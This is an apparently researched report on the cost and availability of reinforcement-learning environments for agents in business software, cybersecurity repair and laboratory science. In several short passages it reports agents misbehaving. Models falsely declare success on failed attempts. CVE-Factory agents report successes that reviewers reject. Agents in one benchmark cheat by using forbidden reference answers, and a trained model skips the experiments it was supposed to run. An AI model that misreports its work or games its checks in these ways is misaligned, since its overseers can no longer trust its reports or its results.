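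A smaller example is easier to inspect because its code and tasks are public. In a November tutorial, NVIDIA (2026) trained the same model to fill in support requests in a purpose-built web application. Its success on 20 held-out tasks rose from 50% to 85%, with seven new successes and no new failures. If training had made no difference, the chance that all seven changes would be improvements is 1 in 128, so the gain is probably real. But it was measured on only one form in one application. In the attempt that NVIDIA analyses, the original model found the right customer and entered the right details, but saved the request with normal priority when it should have been urgent.

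Some evidence suggests that training in one simulated company can help elsewhere. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GLM 4.6 in a simulated customer-support organisation with more than 2,500 records, 23 tools and scoring criteria written by experts. They report that the model also improved on tasks unlike those in training. They all work for the vendor Surge AI, but the result suggests that a company could gain something from an environment built for someone else.

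### What the run cost compared with its tasks

The final run by NVIDIA and Prime Intellect used

128 processors × 11 hours = 1,408 GPU-hours

The GB200 is newer and more expensive than the processors in earlier examples. At an assumed $10 an hour, the run would cost about $14,000. Barber and Denain report prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, so 2,500 tasks would cost $0.5 million to $5 million, or 36 to 355 times as much as the run.

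That ratio exaggerates the difference because it counts only one successful run. Developers usually need several runs to find settings that work, and they also have to pay staff. Suppose there were nine other runs of the same length, and five engineers worked on the project for three months at $300,000 a year each.

The tasks may also have cost much less than the market price. AI models wrote Zapier's tasks, and they may have written many of these 2,500 too. In Zapier's tests, one attempt at a task by a leading model cost up to about $2. If writing and checking a task takes as much model use as 20 such attempts, it costs $40, and 2,500 tasks cost $100,000. With these assumptions, the budget looks like this:

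| Item | Tasks bought from vendors | Tasks written by AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Nine other runs | $127,000 | $127,000 |
| Five engineers for three months | $375,000 | $375,000 |
| 2,500 tasks | $500,000 to $5 million | $100,000 |
| Total | $1.0 million to $5.5 million | $0.6 million |

Tasks make up 49% to 91% of the total cost if the company buys them, and 16% if AI models write them. In the second, cheaper case, engineers' pay is the largest expense, at 61%. Compute isn't the largest expense in either case, and in the cheaper one it would overtake engineers' pay only after 27 full-length runs.

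These figures are rough, and the real project may have looked quite different. Both columns leave out the cost of simulating the applications, which could be close to zero if the companies reused Zapier's simulations. The uncertainty about compute is too small to change the conclusion, because even at $20 an hour the ten runs would cost about $280,000. Whether a small company can afford this kind of training depends mostly on whether AI models can write good enough tasks and whether the company has people who can judge them.

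### What a company learns from its own product

Scale AI concluded from its own experiments that RL for businesses needs data that reflects real workflows, robust environments and infrastructure, scoring that fits the problem, and a strong base model. An open model supplies the last of these. A company that runs the product should have an advantage in data and scoring, because it can see what users ask for and what happens next.

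Prime Intellect sells a service built around this idea. The company records what its agent does for real users, turns the failures into training tasks, trains the model on them and releases the new version. Records of the new version's work then supply the next round of tasks.

Turning a record into a task takes some work. In a hypothetical example, a customer asks a spreadsheet agent which invoice matches a payment of $4,310. The agent answers "invoice 118", and the customer changes it to 181. The correction supplies the right answer, so the company doesn't have to pay an expert to work it out. But the company also needs the workbook exactly as it was when the customer asked. An ordinary log contains only the cells that the agent read, and the model may try to read others during training.

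Customers who don't correct anything are harder to learn from, because some got the right answer while others didn't notice the mistake or gave up. The agent's own report of whether it succeeded is a poor substitute. Shepard and Salimans found that leading models wrongly declared success in 72% to 91% of their failed attempts, depending on the model. A company that used those reports as scores would reward its agent for failed attempts that it reported as successes.

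Customers' data is also sensitive, since a workbook may contain salaries or the terms of an unannounced deal. A model could memorise such details in training and reveal them to another customer.

Ramp and Zapier both used their records more cautiously than Prime Intellect's description suggests. Ramp learned from its logs that searching was the slow part of the job, and Zapier learned from feedback which workflows its agents handled badly. Both companies then generated artificial tasks and wrote their own rules for scoring them. Neither describes using customers' reactions as a training score. In the accounts published so far, owning a product has mostly helped companies know what to build.

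A company's knowledge of its own product and customers can still be worth a lot. Zapier says it handles about two billion tasks a month for 3.7 million companies, and it chose the six fields in AutomationBench by looking at the most common patterns. An outsider might spend just as much on workflows that few people need. Ramp was able to train FastAsk in a close copy of the product's harness, so what the model learned about the three tools and the 15-turn limit applies directly to its real job.

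### Could an outsider do the same?

An outsider could probably reproduce most of FastAsk. Ramp Labs has published the tools, the scoring formula, the main kinds of task and the length of the run. A programmer working with someone who knows corporate finance could write a similar workbook generator. They would have to guess how often real users ask each kind of question and how messy real workbooks are, both of which Ramp can check.

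It is unclear how much that knowledge improves the finished model. Ramp's test used workbooks from the same generator as the training workbooks, and Ramp hasn't reported how often FastAsk answers real customers correctly. An outsider's model could score just as well on a test like this and then do worse in the product. The most useful evidence would come from using real questions to compare a model trained on tasks chosen from logs with one trained on an outsider's guesses.

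An outsider can cheaply build a first version for Zapier's kind of work by starting from the public tasks and simulated applications. But those tasks reflect what Zapier's customers found difficult in early 2026, and the outsider won't see what those customers complain about next year.

Outsiders can get around this by working for a company that has the records. According to NVIDIA, Scale AI trained Nemotron for the accounting firm EY, to examine companies before a merger, and for Skydance, to handle vendor credit. AfterQuery, another data company, trained it to analyse credit agreements for Hebbia, which sells AI tools to financial firms. In such an arrangement, the customer can supply examples and judge the results, while the data company provides the engineers. NVIDIA doesn't say in its announcement how the companies divided the work or who keeps the environments.

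A data company that works with many customers may even gain an advantage over each of them, since variety mattered most in He and colleagues' experiments and a single product provides only one environment. But the customers would have to let it reuse what it built for them, and some of them compete with one another.

The company with the product also has to decide whether a specialist is worth the effort. Sacra warns that cheaper and better general models could weaken the case for customising open ones. FastAsk beat a Claude model that Anthropic has since replaced, so Ramp would have to compare it with newer models to know whether it is still better. Even if it no longer gives better answers, it may be worth keeping because it is fast and cheap to run.

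## Cybersecurity, where single flaws are well covered and long operations are not

Security teams have an extra reason to want a specialist agent built on an open model, since many companies forbid staff to send source code to an outside provider. But the availability of training data is "the binding constraint", according to *CyberForge*, an August 2026 paper by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, whose team includes staff of NIST, the US standards institute. *SelfOp* (2026) makes a similar complaint about RL, which needs a working environment for each flaw, saying that these environments are expensive to build and don't vary much.

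Whether training environments are the bottleneck in cybersecurity depends on the kind of work. Anyone can download hundreds of competition puzzles and several thousand real or realistic flaws in single programs. Only a few simplified simulators exist for defending a whole network over days or weeks.

### Competition puzzles

In a capture-the-flag contest, players search a deliberately insecure program or file for a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Scoring takes almost no work, because the grader only compares the submitted text with the right answer.

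Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, turned 658 capture-the-flag (CTF) security puzzles into training environments. The puzzles come from an Arizona State University teaching archive of contests held between 2011 and 2025. An expert may need an hour to get one running, while the team's automated system took half a second on average. Of the 658 environments, 650 passed every check in three separate builds.

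Two open models then solved 274 of the puzzles, sometimes with hints from solutions that human players had published. The team kept at most two successful rollouts per puzzle, which left 486 training examples, and used them to fine-tune three sizes of Qwen3. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 22.0% to 31.9% on average across three contest benchmarks, a gain of 9.9 points. The two smaller models gained 5.6 points each. (Cyber-Zero, which simulates its transcripts without running any puzzles, reached 33.4% at the same size with 9,464 examples.)

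Even then, the supply of puzzles wasn't the immediate limit. Neither model solved the other 384 puzzles, so more than half of the collection contributed nothing to training. A stronger model could have produced more training data from the same set, but Zhuo and colleagues avoided models from OpenAI and Anthropic because of restrictions on training with their output.

However, puzzles are a poor match for a defender's job, because each has a guaranteed answer and most reward breaking in. More than a third of the 658 puzzles are about cryptography, and only 21 are about web applications. Lbath and colleagues argue that skills learned in such idealised settings transfer badly to real software.

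### Confirmed bugs in real programs

OSS-Fuzz, which Google launched in 2016, is the largest public source of real flaws. The service feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs and records those that cause crashes. By August 2025 it had covered more than 1,000 projects and helped fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities. Xiaomi's team used it for the cybersecurity training described earlier, and *MiMo-V2.6* calls its volume "unmatched by other security tasks".

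Old bugs are hard to train on because the software around them changes. In *ARVO*, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of the old versions they tried would no longer build with existing tools, often because software they depended on had changed. They also found mistakes in 1,518 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records (14.5%).

Their own system rebuilt 81% of the flaws they attempted, for a total of 6,138 across 311 projects. Each flaw comes with an input that triggers it, the fix, and ready-made containers for the program before and after the fix. The fix is the right one in about 89% of cases.

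An earlier group spent more than 3,600 hours rebuilding 368 flaws by hand, nearly ten hours each. At that pace and $100 an hour, it would cost about $6 million to produce the 6,138 rebuilt flaws that anyone can now download.

This archive is incomplete as a training set for defenders. It covers only memory errors in C and C++ that make a program crash, so it has no examples of flaws such as a website showing one customer another customer's invoices. Repair tasks also need tests of normal behaviour, because an agent can stop a crash by deleting the feature that caused it.

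*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) applies a stricter standard. With the developers' fix in place, the program has to build, handle the input that used to crash it, and pass both the regression tests and the developers' own tests. The resulting set has 112 flaws from 84 projects. It is meant for measuring agents, so its small size doesn't show how many flaws could meet the standard.

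The programs are realistic. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests agents on the whole process from finding a flaw to patching it, and its median project has about 613,000 lines of code in 1,811 files. These projects are much larger than contest puzzles, but the agent still works on one program at a time.

### Rebuilding disclosed flaws

The public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, known as CVEs, covers far more kinds of flaw, and it gained 7,152 entries in December 2025 alone. Lbath and colleagues object that a training set made from disclosed flaws can grow only as fast as people find and publish them. The more immediate problem is that entries are usually just short descriptions with some links, and many concern proprietary software or special hardware that a researcher can't run.

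*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a team of AI agents to turn more than 1,000 CVE entries into repair tasks with working software and tests. Experts report spending 5 to 24 hours on each flaw, while the agents averaged 48 minutes.

The agents' own reports of success were unreliable. In a trial on 554 recent flaws, they reported 499 successes, but human reviewers rejected 187 of those. The most common fault, found in 94 cases, was writing a stand-in for the vulnerable software instead of installing it. Sometimes the agents couldn't install the original because it had disappeared or cost money. The team later built an AI judge that agreed with human reviewers on all 500 flaws in a further check, so AI may be able to do much of this reviewing in future.

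The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 4,000 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.5 working on the tasks. Its score on a test of 190 recent flaws rose from 5.3% to 35.8%. When they instead trained the same model on 4,000 transcripts from general command-line tasks, it reached 21.7%. So about 16 of the 30 points gained didn't require security environments. The other 14 may not be entirely due to security content, because the general transcripts came from only 400 tasks.

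### Training agents to write safer code

Defenders also benefit if coding agents introduce fewer flaws. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents 679 tasks, built from 344 repositories, in which the agent has to add a feature. One set of tests checks that the feature works, and another checks that it is secure. The instructions don't mention the security risk, just as a customer's request usually wouldn't.

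Like the bug-fixing tests discussed earlier, security tests may reject a sound solution. The team had AI agents write new tests that check only whether an attack succeeds, not how the code prevents it. On tasks that already had human-written security tests, this cut the rate of wrongful rejections by 83%.

Better tests also produced a somewhat better model. Qwen3.5-4B gained 19.7 points on working features and 6.2 on secure ones when trained with the generated tests, compared with 14.9 and 4.4 with the human-written tests. In both cases, the model improved much more at making features work than at making them secure.

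In a related benchmark, various agents had access to each project's history and the internet. They cheated in 16% of 5,174 runs by finding and using the reference answer, although the instructions forbade it. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the history from their own tasks and blocked network access.

Such work can require only modest computing power. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes RL on 655 secure-coding tasks with eight A100 processors, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

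### CyberForge's planted flaws

Lbath and colleagues have AI agents plant new flaws in copies of open-source C and C++ projects, so they don't depend on disclosed ones. SWE-smith did something similar with ordinary bugs, which only had to make a test fail. A realistic security flaw is harder to validate, because all of the project's tests must still pass, and a separate check must confirm that the flaw is real and absent from the original version.

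Only 1,034 of 16,172 attempts (6.4%) met both conditions. They cover 80 projects and 63 categories of weakness. The team doesn't give the cost, but if each attempt used a dollar's worth of model calls, an accepted flaw would cost about $16, far below the $200 that vendors charge for the cheapest tasks.

The planted flaws resemble real ones in at least one respect, which is the functions that the edits touch. On a statistical measure of this, the planted flaws differ from real fixes by 0.165, while two collections of real fixes differ from each other by 0.190. This is little evidence of whether the planted flaws are as subtle as experienced programmers' mistakes.

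The training was supervised fine-tuning, with no RL. Two teacher models attempted to repair the flaws, and the team trained three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 4 on the successful transcripts. One teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and the other was the largest of the three Gemma models, so in one case a model learned from its own successes. These are the shares of 150 repair tasks that each model solved on SEC-bench, a test based on real flaws:

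| Model | Before training | Gemma 4 31B as teacher | GPT-5.4-mini as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (smallest) | 6.0% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

The gains range from 3.3 to 14.7 points, or 5 to 22 tasks. The best student came within two tasks of GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 74.0%. Each training run used a single H200 processor. At $3 per GPU-hour, even a full week would cost about $500.

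All six students also improved on PatchEval, a set of 230 flaws in code written in programming languages absent from the training data, but some gains were small. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, the 31-billion-parameter model rose from 12.2% to 14.8% with the better teacher, about six more tasks, and gained 0.2 points when it learned from itself.

Part of what the student models learned had little to do with security. Training raised the share of tasks on which the 12-billion-parameter model tested its work after an edit from 21% to 83%, but its success rate when it tested its work hardly changed. Transcripts of ordinary bug fixing might have taught it the same habit. The largest model already tested its work on 93% of tasks before training. Its success rate when it tested its work rose by 10 points, which looks more like an improvement in repair skill.

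### Is training data the binding constraint?

CyberForge provides some support for its claim. It trained the 12-billion-parameter model on different numbers of transcripts from the same teacher. With 220 transcripts, the model scored 3.6%, worse than before training. It scored 12.1% with 440 and 16.0% with 880. The scores showed no sign of levelling off.

However, this experiment varied the number of transcripts, and a developer can record transcripts of several attempts at the same flaw. A better teacher also added 8 points to the largest model's score with the same planted flaws, and the untrained 31-billion-parameter model beat the best trained 12-billion-parameter model by 41 points. A larger base model therefore added far more than training did, which counts against data being the bottleneck.

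The smallest model had a different problem. After learning from GPT-5.4-mini, it solved 14 tasks, but none of the nine it had solved before. It apparently had too little capacity to learn the new work without losing the old. If so, training it on more flaws wouldn't help much.

The public supply is also larger than the phrase "binding constraint" implies. Lbath and colleagues compare CyberForge with ten other systems, but ARVO isn't among them. These are the main public sets that a developer could train on:

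| Kind of work | Set | Public tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | CTF-Dojo | 658 | Past competitions |
| Single flaws | ARVO | 6,138 | Confirmed bugs in C and C++ |
| Single flaws | CyberForge | 1,034 | Flaws planted by AI agents |
| Single flaws | CVE-Factory | just over 1,000 | Disclosed flaws in many languages |
| Single flaws | Xiaomi's release | about 1,000 | Vulnerability reproduction |
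| Single flaws | AuraGym (from *AuraForge*) | 679 | Past security fixes |

The single-flaw sets add up to nearly 10,000 entries, though some may overlap, and ARVO's entries need more tests before they can serve as repair tasks. Developers also have to exclude from training any flaw that appears in the benchmarks used to evaluate the agent. CyberGym, for example, draws on ARVO and contains 1,507 flaws, according to *Mastermind* (2026).

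That is about a twentieth of the 198,000 software tasks that Prime Intellect lists, so security is clearly behind ordinary programming. But SWE-Gym brought large gains with only about 2,400 tasks. It is fair to call finished, carefully checked repair tasks scarce, but much less fair to say that of the raw material.

### Antares and the search for flawed files

In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) at the network equipment company Cisco trained three very small models to find security flaws, the step before repairing them. Each model gets a general category of weakness and read-only access to a repository. It can run up to 15 search commands before it predicts which files contain the flaw.

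The models started as IBM's open Granite models, which have 350 million to 3 billion parameters and scored close to zero on this work. The team fine-tuned them on security reasoning and recorded searches, then trained them with GRPO on repositories with known flaws. Each stage ran on one server with eight H100 processors.

The test has 500 tasks from 290 repositories. Its main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of files the model flagged that are flawed with the share of flawed files it found. The largest Antares model scored 0.223. GPT-5.5 scored 0.229 at its highest reasoning setting, and GLM-5.2, an open model more than 200 times larger than the Antares model, scored 0.186. In this case, training on the right tasks made up for the difference in size.

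All of these scores are low. On average, about 30% of the files that Antares named were flawed, and it found 22% of the flawed files. Every repository in the test contained a flaw of the stated category, so the results don't show how often the model would raise a false alarm on a repository without one. A security team would need to know that rate before running the model every night. Running it would be cheap, at less than $0.002 per search.

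The RL tasks came from a private collection, and Vijay and colleagues don't say how many there were. Outsiders can use the two smaller models, which Cisco released, but can't repeat the training without the tasks. Another company could probably build a similar collection, though, because public records of past fixes show which files developers changed.

### Why a network is harder to copy than a program

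Someone defending a company's network watches many machines for signs of an intruder and must decide when to disconnect a machine, restore it or leave it alone. There is much less research on agents for this work. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, finds that most research concerns single flaws or attacks. Agents for security operations often gather the evidence but don't contain the attack or restore the affected systems.

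Existing simulators are simple. MiniCAGE, a copy of a widely reused environment, has 13 machines and two scripted attackers, according to *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026). A large company may have tens of thousands of machines. Most of these simulators also predate language-model agents. They give a small neural network a list of numbers and let it choose from a fixed menu of actions, whereas a language model would work with logs and a command line.

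A more faithful copy needs software that researchers often can't get. *AutoSUT* (2026) looked for freely installable packages to match eight pairs, each consisting of a real attack campaign and a flaw it used. Only one pair could be rebuilt automatically, because the other seven needed Windows components, dedicated appliances or enterprise servers.

Combining several programs is difficult even when they are all free. In Luo and colleagues' trial, agents did slightly better on tasks with two containers than on tasks with one, because most two-container tasks paired a standard web application with a database. With three or four containers, their success rate fell 10% below the single-container level.

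A simulated network also needs varied attackers and ordinary users. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) collected advice from a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. They warn that a defender trained against a predictable attacker will fail against a different one. If the simulation has no ordinary users, the agent may learn a defence that stops everyone from working.

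Training on the live network would solve these problems, but *Ask the Expert* (2026) notes that an untrained agent's exploration can seriously degrade service for real users.

### Resets and scores

Resetting a network takes more than starting a fresh container, because every rollout needs its own set of machines. Suppose a realistic copy has 50 machines and each rollout lasts eight hours. A group of 64 rollouts then takes

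50 machines × 64 rollouts × 8 hours = 25,600 machine-hours

At an assumed $0.05 per machine-hour, one group on one task would cost $1,280, before the cost of running the model. The developer could shorten the rollouts, but then the agent would miss slow attacks. Hicks and colleagues point out that some intruders get into a network months or years before they act.

Many simulators also make attacker and defender take turns. In a real network both act at once, and restoring a server may take minutes while the attacker carries on elsewhere. An agent trained in a turn-based simulator may therefore rely on time it won't have in practice.

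Scoring is at least as hard, because defence has no equivalent of a pass-or-fail test suite. Hicks and colleagues give a typical scheme that subtracts 2 points when an attacker takes over a machine and 1 point when the defender restores one, and adds 0.1 when the defender does nothing. Under this scheme, the defender loses the same 2 points for a receptionist's laptop as for the payroll server. McFadden and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to lock every account, which keeps intruders out but makes the network useless.

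Someone who knows the organisation has to decide what each machine is worth. For *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), staff at Sweden's defence procurement agency designed the original network and set the values for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its parts. Even with sensible values, the agent can't tell from one score for the whole network's health which of its actions helped.

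Published successes in this field deserve some caution. McFadden and colleagues checked 66 papers on deep RL for security for 11 methodological problems and found an average of 5.8 per paper. Two thirds of the papers did not properly check whether results held up across repeated training runs, and 71% did not fully show that training had settled before it ended. Only seven of the papers were about network defence, so these figures describe deep RL for security as a whole.

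Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, supported four simulators of increasing realism. Researchers had some success moving an agent trained in one of the simpler ones to a system with real hardware, though this took a lot of engineering. New environments are still appearing, including one in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026).

Hicks and colleagues think the main bottleneck in network defence is turning a particular defence problem into something an agent can learn from, rather than RL algorithms. If they are right, environments limit this work much more than they limit the repair of single flaws, but building more simulated networks would not be enough. Each simulation needs people who know how the real network behaves, and the organisation that runs the network is best placed to provide them. Hicks and colleagues advise starting with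 the smallest simulation that keeps the important decisions, then checking it against real machines. An outsider with an open model could build the small simulation but would need the organisation's cooperation to check it.

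## Laboratory work, where the physical world sets the pace

A simulated company network is expensive, but it is only software, while a laboratory environment also includes physical samples and instruments. Suppose a materials lab wants a coating that protects steel from rust. Someone has to analyse measurements of earlier coatings, decide which mixtures to test next, then mix, apply and bake them.

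An agent could do any of these jobs, but they differ greatly as training environments. Analysis needs only files and a program, so a developer can reset it in seconds and run hundreds of copies. To practise choosing mixtures, an agent needs a simulator or a real experiment to supply the result of each test it requests. Handling needs a robot, and it can involve physical changes that can't be reset, such as rust on a steel plate.

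### Analysing data

Scientists publish plenty of code but rarely a test of whether its results are right, so Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *D3-Gym*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the graders. They built 565 tasks, at a cost of about $3 each, from 239 scientific code repositories in chemistry, bioinformatics, geography and psychology. In each task, the agent gets real data files and has to write a program that produces a result such as a map or a table. To make the grader, the team first ran a reference program adapted from the scientists' own code. Claude then planned which outputs to check and how much they could vary, and wrote the grader from that plan.

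To test the method, doctoral students spent 175 hours writing graders for 50 tasks. On 424 solutions by two leading models, the machine-written graders agreed with the human-written ones 87.5% of the time. That is only slightly better than a grader that rejected everything, which would have agreed about 86% of the time because the human-written graders rejected about 86% of the solutions.

The published rates imply that the machine-written graders accepted about 72 solutions, only 39 of which were correct, and rejected another 20 correct ones. A model trained on the accepted solutions would therefore imitate many wrong answers.

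Moussa and colleagues still improved Qwen3 models by fine-tuning them, without any RL, on rollouts that passed these graders. With three attempts per task, Qwen3-32B solved 28 of the 102 tasks in a separate science benchmark (27.4%), up from 20 (19.6%) before training. For the 14-billion-parameter model, access to the environment helped more than a somewhat stronger teacher. It gained 5.9 points from training on its own successful rollouts and nothing from training on the 32-billion-parameter model's.

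Simulation codes are easier to grade, since they usually come with test problems and have to obey physical laws. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, made 64 environments and 2,812 tasks from 27 scientific codebases, which model such things as ocean currents and plasmas. About nine in ten tasks ask the agent to repair faulty code. The grader runs the repaired simulation and compares each physical quantity c with a reference value r:

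|c − r| ≤ a + ρ|r|

Here a is a fixed tolerance and ρ a proportional one. If the reference sea temperature is 15 °C, a is 0.01 °C and ρ is 0.001, the result may differ from it by up to 0.025 °C. No such tolerance would work for simulations that involve randomness or amplify tiny differences, so the grader instead compares quantities that should stay stable, such as averages or total energy. Experts choose the quantities and tolerances once for each environment, and many tasks reuse them.

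The team used RL to train Qwen3.5-4B to repair a plasma code and an ocean code. After 30 training steps, its average score rose from 0.357 to 0.857 on 14 plasma tasks kept out of training, and from 0.286 to 0.571 on 21 ocean tasks. The instructions gave the file, the line and the type of edit, so the model had to work out the correct physics but not find the fault. The test tasks came from the same two codebases as the training tasks, and the model may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

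An earlier run failed because attempts that reached the limit on turns or tokens scored 0, a problem that matters for any long experiment. The model learned to write less in each turn, and its average score fell below the starting level. The team fixed this by counting those attempts in the group's average but leaving them out of the weight update.

The simulations were not the bottleneck in training, even though some attempts rebuilt a solver and ran a full simulation. A typical step took 3,210 seconds, including 751 to produce the rollouts and 2,069 to update the weights. At that pace, 30 steps take about 27 hours.

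A developer can also start from the answer and work back to a question. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, collected 1,780 scientific software tools, linked tools whose outputs could serve as inputs to others, ran the resulting chains, and had a language model write a question for each. Fine-tuning on these records raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 6.7 points. The answers are reliable because the tools produced them, but the questions reflect what the tools can do, which may not be what a scientist needs to know.

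Environments of this kind have existed for several years, and Geng and colleagues list FutureHouse's Aviary among the earlier ones. Analysis now looks much like software engineering did at the start of its growth, with plenty of published code to work from but too few good graders.

### Choosing the next experiment

To score a choice of experiments, the grader needs an answer that the agent can't look up. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, November 2026) generates such answers by program. In one simple puzzle, the agent must find the one contaminated sample among 32 using five tests, each of which can pool any number of samples. It can succeed reliably only by halving the candidates with each test, since 2⁵ = 32. The agent sees the complete scoring rule, and a program checks its final answer against the hidden answer.

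The collection has 27 types of puzzle and simulated experiment at 178 levels of difficulty. To guard against shortcuts, Lorup tried scripted strategies on 64 examples of each level. It kept a level only if a near-ideal strategy solved at least 75% of the examples, the best strategy without real reasoning solved at most 25%, and known shortcuts solved at most 35%.

For the main RL study, Lorup built separate tasks that resemble a working lab more closely. The agent gets a claim about a treatment, the lab's data, a log of known faults, a budget for new measurements, and the lab's rule for turning a statistical result into a decision. It has seven tool calls to analyse the data, run a simulated replication, and decide whether to keep, revise or reject the claim, or to call the evidence insufficient. The grader recomputes every analysis behind the decision.

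A common mistake is to treat measurements as independent when they aren't. Suppose the materials lab bakes 80 steel plates in four ovens, two for the new coating and two for the old one. If the ovens differ, the lab has only four independent results. An agent that assumes it has 80 will be far too confident, and the grader will reject its answer even if the decision happens to be right.

Lorup trained a 9-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3.5 for 16 updates, each on 24 new tasks with eight attempts per task. The 3,072 attempts took 9.4 hours on one B200 processor, which would cost about $94 at an assumed $10 an hour. On 30 tasks not used in training, the model's success rate rose from 22.1% to 72.1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 44.6% with the same tools and output limits.

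The improvement carried over poorly to other work:

| Test | Before RL | After RL | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 new replication tasks | 22.1% | 72.1% | 44.6% |
| Comparing two measurement methods | 14.1% | 12.5% | 35.9% |
| Broader lab data analysis | 50.1% | 60.5% | 84.9% |
| Workflows built from published real data | 44.7% | 45.4% | 89.5% |

DeepSeek's model had a larger output allowance on the last two tests, so those comparisons aren't equal. The 10-point gain on broader analysis came from finishing more answers within the limits. Accuracy didn't change on questions the model answered both before and after training. The score on real data is less certain, because it reached 58.6% after 12 updates and then fell.

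A second run replaced a third of the training tasks with comparisons of measurement methods. It raised success on these comparisons from 14.1% to 32.8%, but reached only 58.3% on replication. There was only one run of each type, so the difference could partly be chance, but a lab probably can't rely on training with one kind of simulated experiment to improve results on the others.

Exact grading also didn't ensure that the model experimented. In another part of the study, the same starting model learned from its successful attempts at many kinds of puzzle. In one kind, the agent must find the combined effect of several causes, which it should measure by changing them. The model skipped this experiment and estimated the effect from existing data in 5 of 23 cases before training and 19 of 24 after, while its success rate on these puzzles hardly changed. Lorup recommends checking the record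 of each attempt to confirm that the agent ran the experiment.

The full collection is available only under licence, though 48 examples are free. Qiu, Li and Wang's *ChemWorld* (2026) is an open alternative that simulates processes such as heating, crystallisation and distillation. It can replay any sequence of actions exactly, including failed ones, and can change one hidden law while keeping the instruments and instructions the same. For example, a reaction might run more slowly in one copy of the world than in another, which an agent would notice by measuring the reaction but not by relying on a textbook.

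Physical experiments are hard to repeat this strictly because they rarely start from exactly the same state. Qiu and colleagues checked that their software behaves consistently in 52 newly generated worlds, but they did not compare agents or test whether skills learned there work in a real lab.

### Handling equipment

Simulators for laboratory robots can reset a spilled beaker instantly. In *LabUtopia*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 30 tasks, from pressing a button to cleaning a beaker, in more than 100 simulated labs. Scoring is simple because the grader checks whether the objects stay where they should be for two seconds after the robot finishes.

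The chemistry is much less faithful. When substances mix, a small language model, GPT-4o mini, infers the product and colour change using a database of 200 substances. If the model is wrong, the robot trains on incorrect chemistry. Touch sensors were also switched off, so a robot trained under these settings can't learn to feel whether a cap is tight.

Li and colleagues trained two methods to imitate 150 demonstrations per task. The better one completed the first of seven steps in cleaning a beaker 99.3% of the time, but the last step only 1.6%. It picked up objects of unfamiliar shapes and sizes in 1.7% of attempts.

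More simulated data helps with some of this. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated 10,000 laboratory scenes and scripted demonstrations for 16 kinds of robot, and kept only the successful demonstrations. Its model averaged 71.1% on six LabUtopia tasks, compared with 63.3% for the next best model.

Pouring was the hardest task, and none of the nine models tested reached 50%. In the simulator that produced the demonstrations, the liquid is a coloured shape that moves to the second container when the pour succeeds. A robot can learn the right arm movement from these demonstrations, but not how to avoid drips.

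The team also tested its model on a physical arm, and the model succeeded more than 70% of the time under most conditions. However, the team had collected 50 demonstrations for each task, and two other models did about as well. The test therefore shows that robots can learn these movements, but not that training in simulation alone is enough.

Force sensors can make up for some of a simulator's errors. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues rehearse robot operations in a simulated copy of the lab before approved trials on the real equipment. The camera and calibration were not accurate enough for fine insertions, so the robot had to rely on force sensors.

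Newer projects try to expand what simulators cover. *Labimus* (2026) simulates a humanoid robot's hands in a chemistry lab, and *Lab2Sim* (2026) generates interactive equipment from videos of its operation. *Keyframe-Guided Structured Rewards for Reinforcement Learning in Long-Horizon Laboratory Robotics* (2026) addresses how to score long robot tasks.

### How long would 32,000 experiments take?

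Suppose the materials lab has no simulator and wants to train its agent with RL on real coatings. It has 500 tasks and makes 64 attempts at each, with one experiment per attempt:

500 × 64 = 32,000 experiments

If each of the 32,000 experiments takes a day and the lab has 100 automated stations, a single pass over the tasks takes 320 days. Kourabi and Patel estimate that one biology experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, the pass would cost $16 million, about six times what Xiaomi spent on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. One of Xiaomi's training steps, with 25,088 rollouts, would take 251 days on these stations.

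Buying more stations speeds up training only up to a point, because RL needs rollouts from the model's current weights and each update has to wait for its experiments. Ramp's spreadsheet model needed 100 updates, which at a day per experiment would take 100 days even with unlimited stations. Developers can shorten this somewhat by training on slightly outdated rollouts, as Geng and colleagues did, but then the model learns from experiments that an earlier version of it chose.

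There are several ways to reduce the time:

| Method | Real experiments | Time on 100 stations | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 attempts per task | 32,000 | 320 days | – |
| 8 attempts per task | 4,000 | 40 days | Learning on hard tasks |
| 96 small experiments per plate | 32,000 | 4 days | Separate control of each experiment |
| Simulation, with 1% repeated for real | 320 | 3–4 days | Effects missing from the simulator |
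| Recorded results only | 0 | None | Anything nobody has measured |

Cutting the attempts to eight works well for tasks of medium difficulty. At a pass rate of 25%, about 90% of groups of eight still contain both a pass and a failure. At a pass rate of 2%, only 15% do, compared with 73% of groups of 64, so with eight attempts the model would learn nothing from most of the hard tasks.

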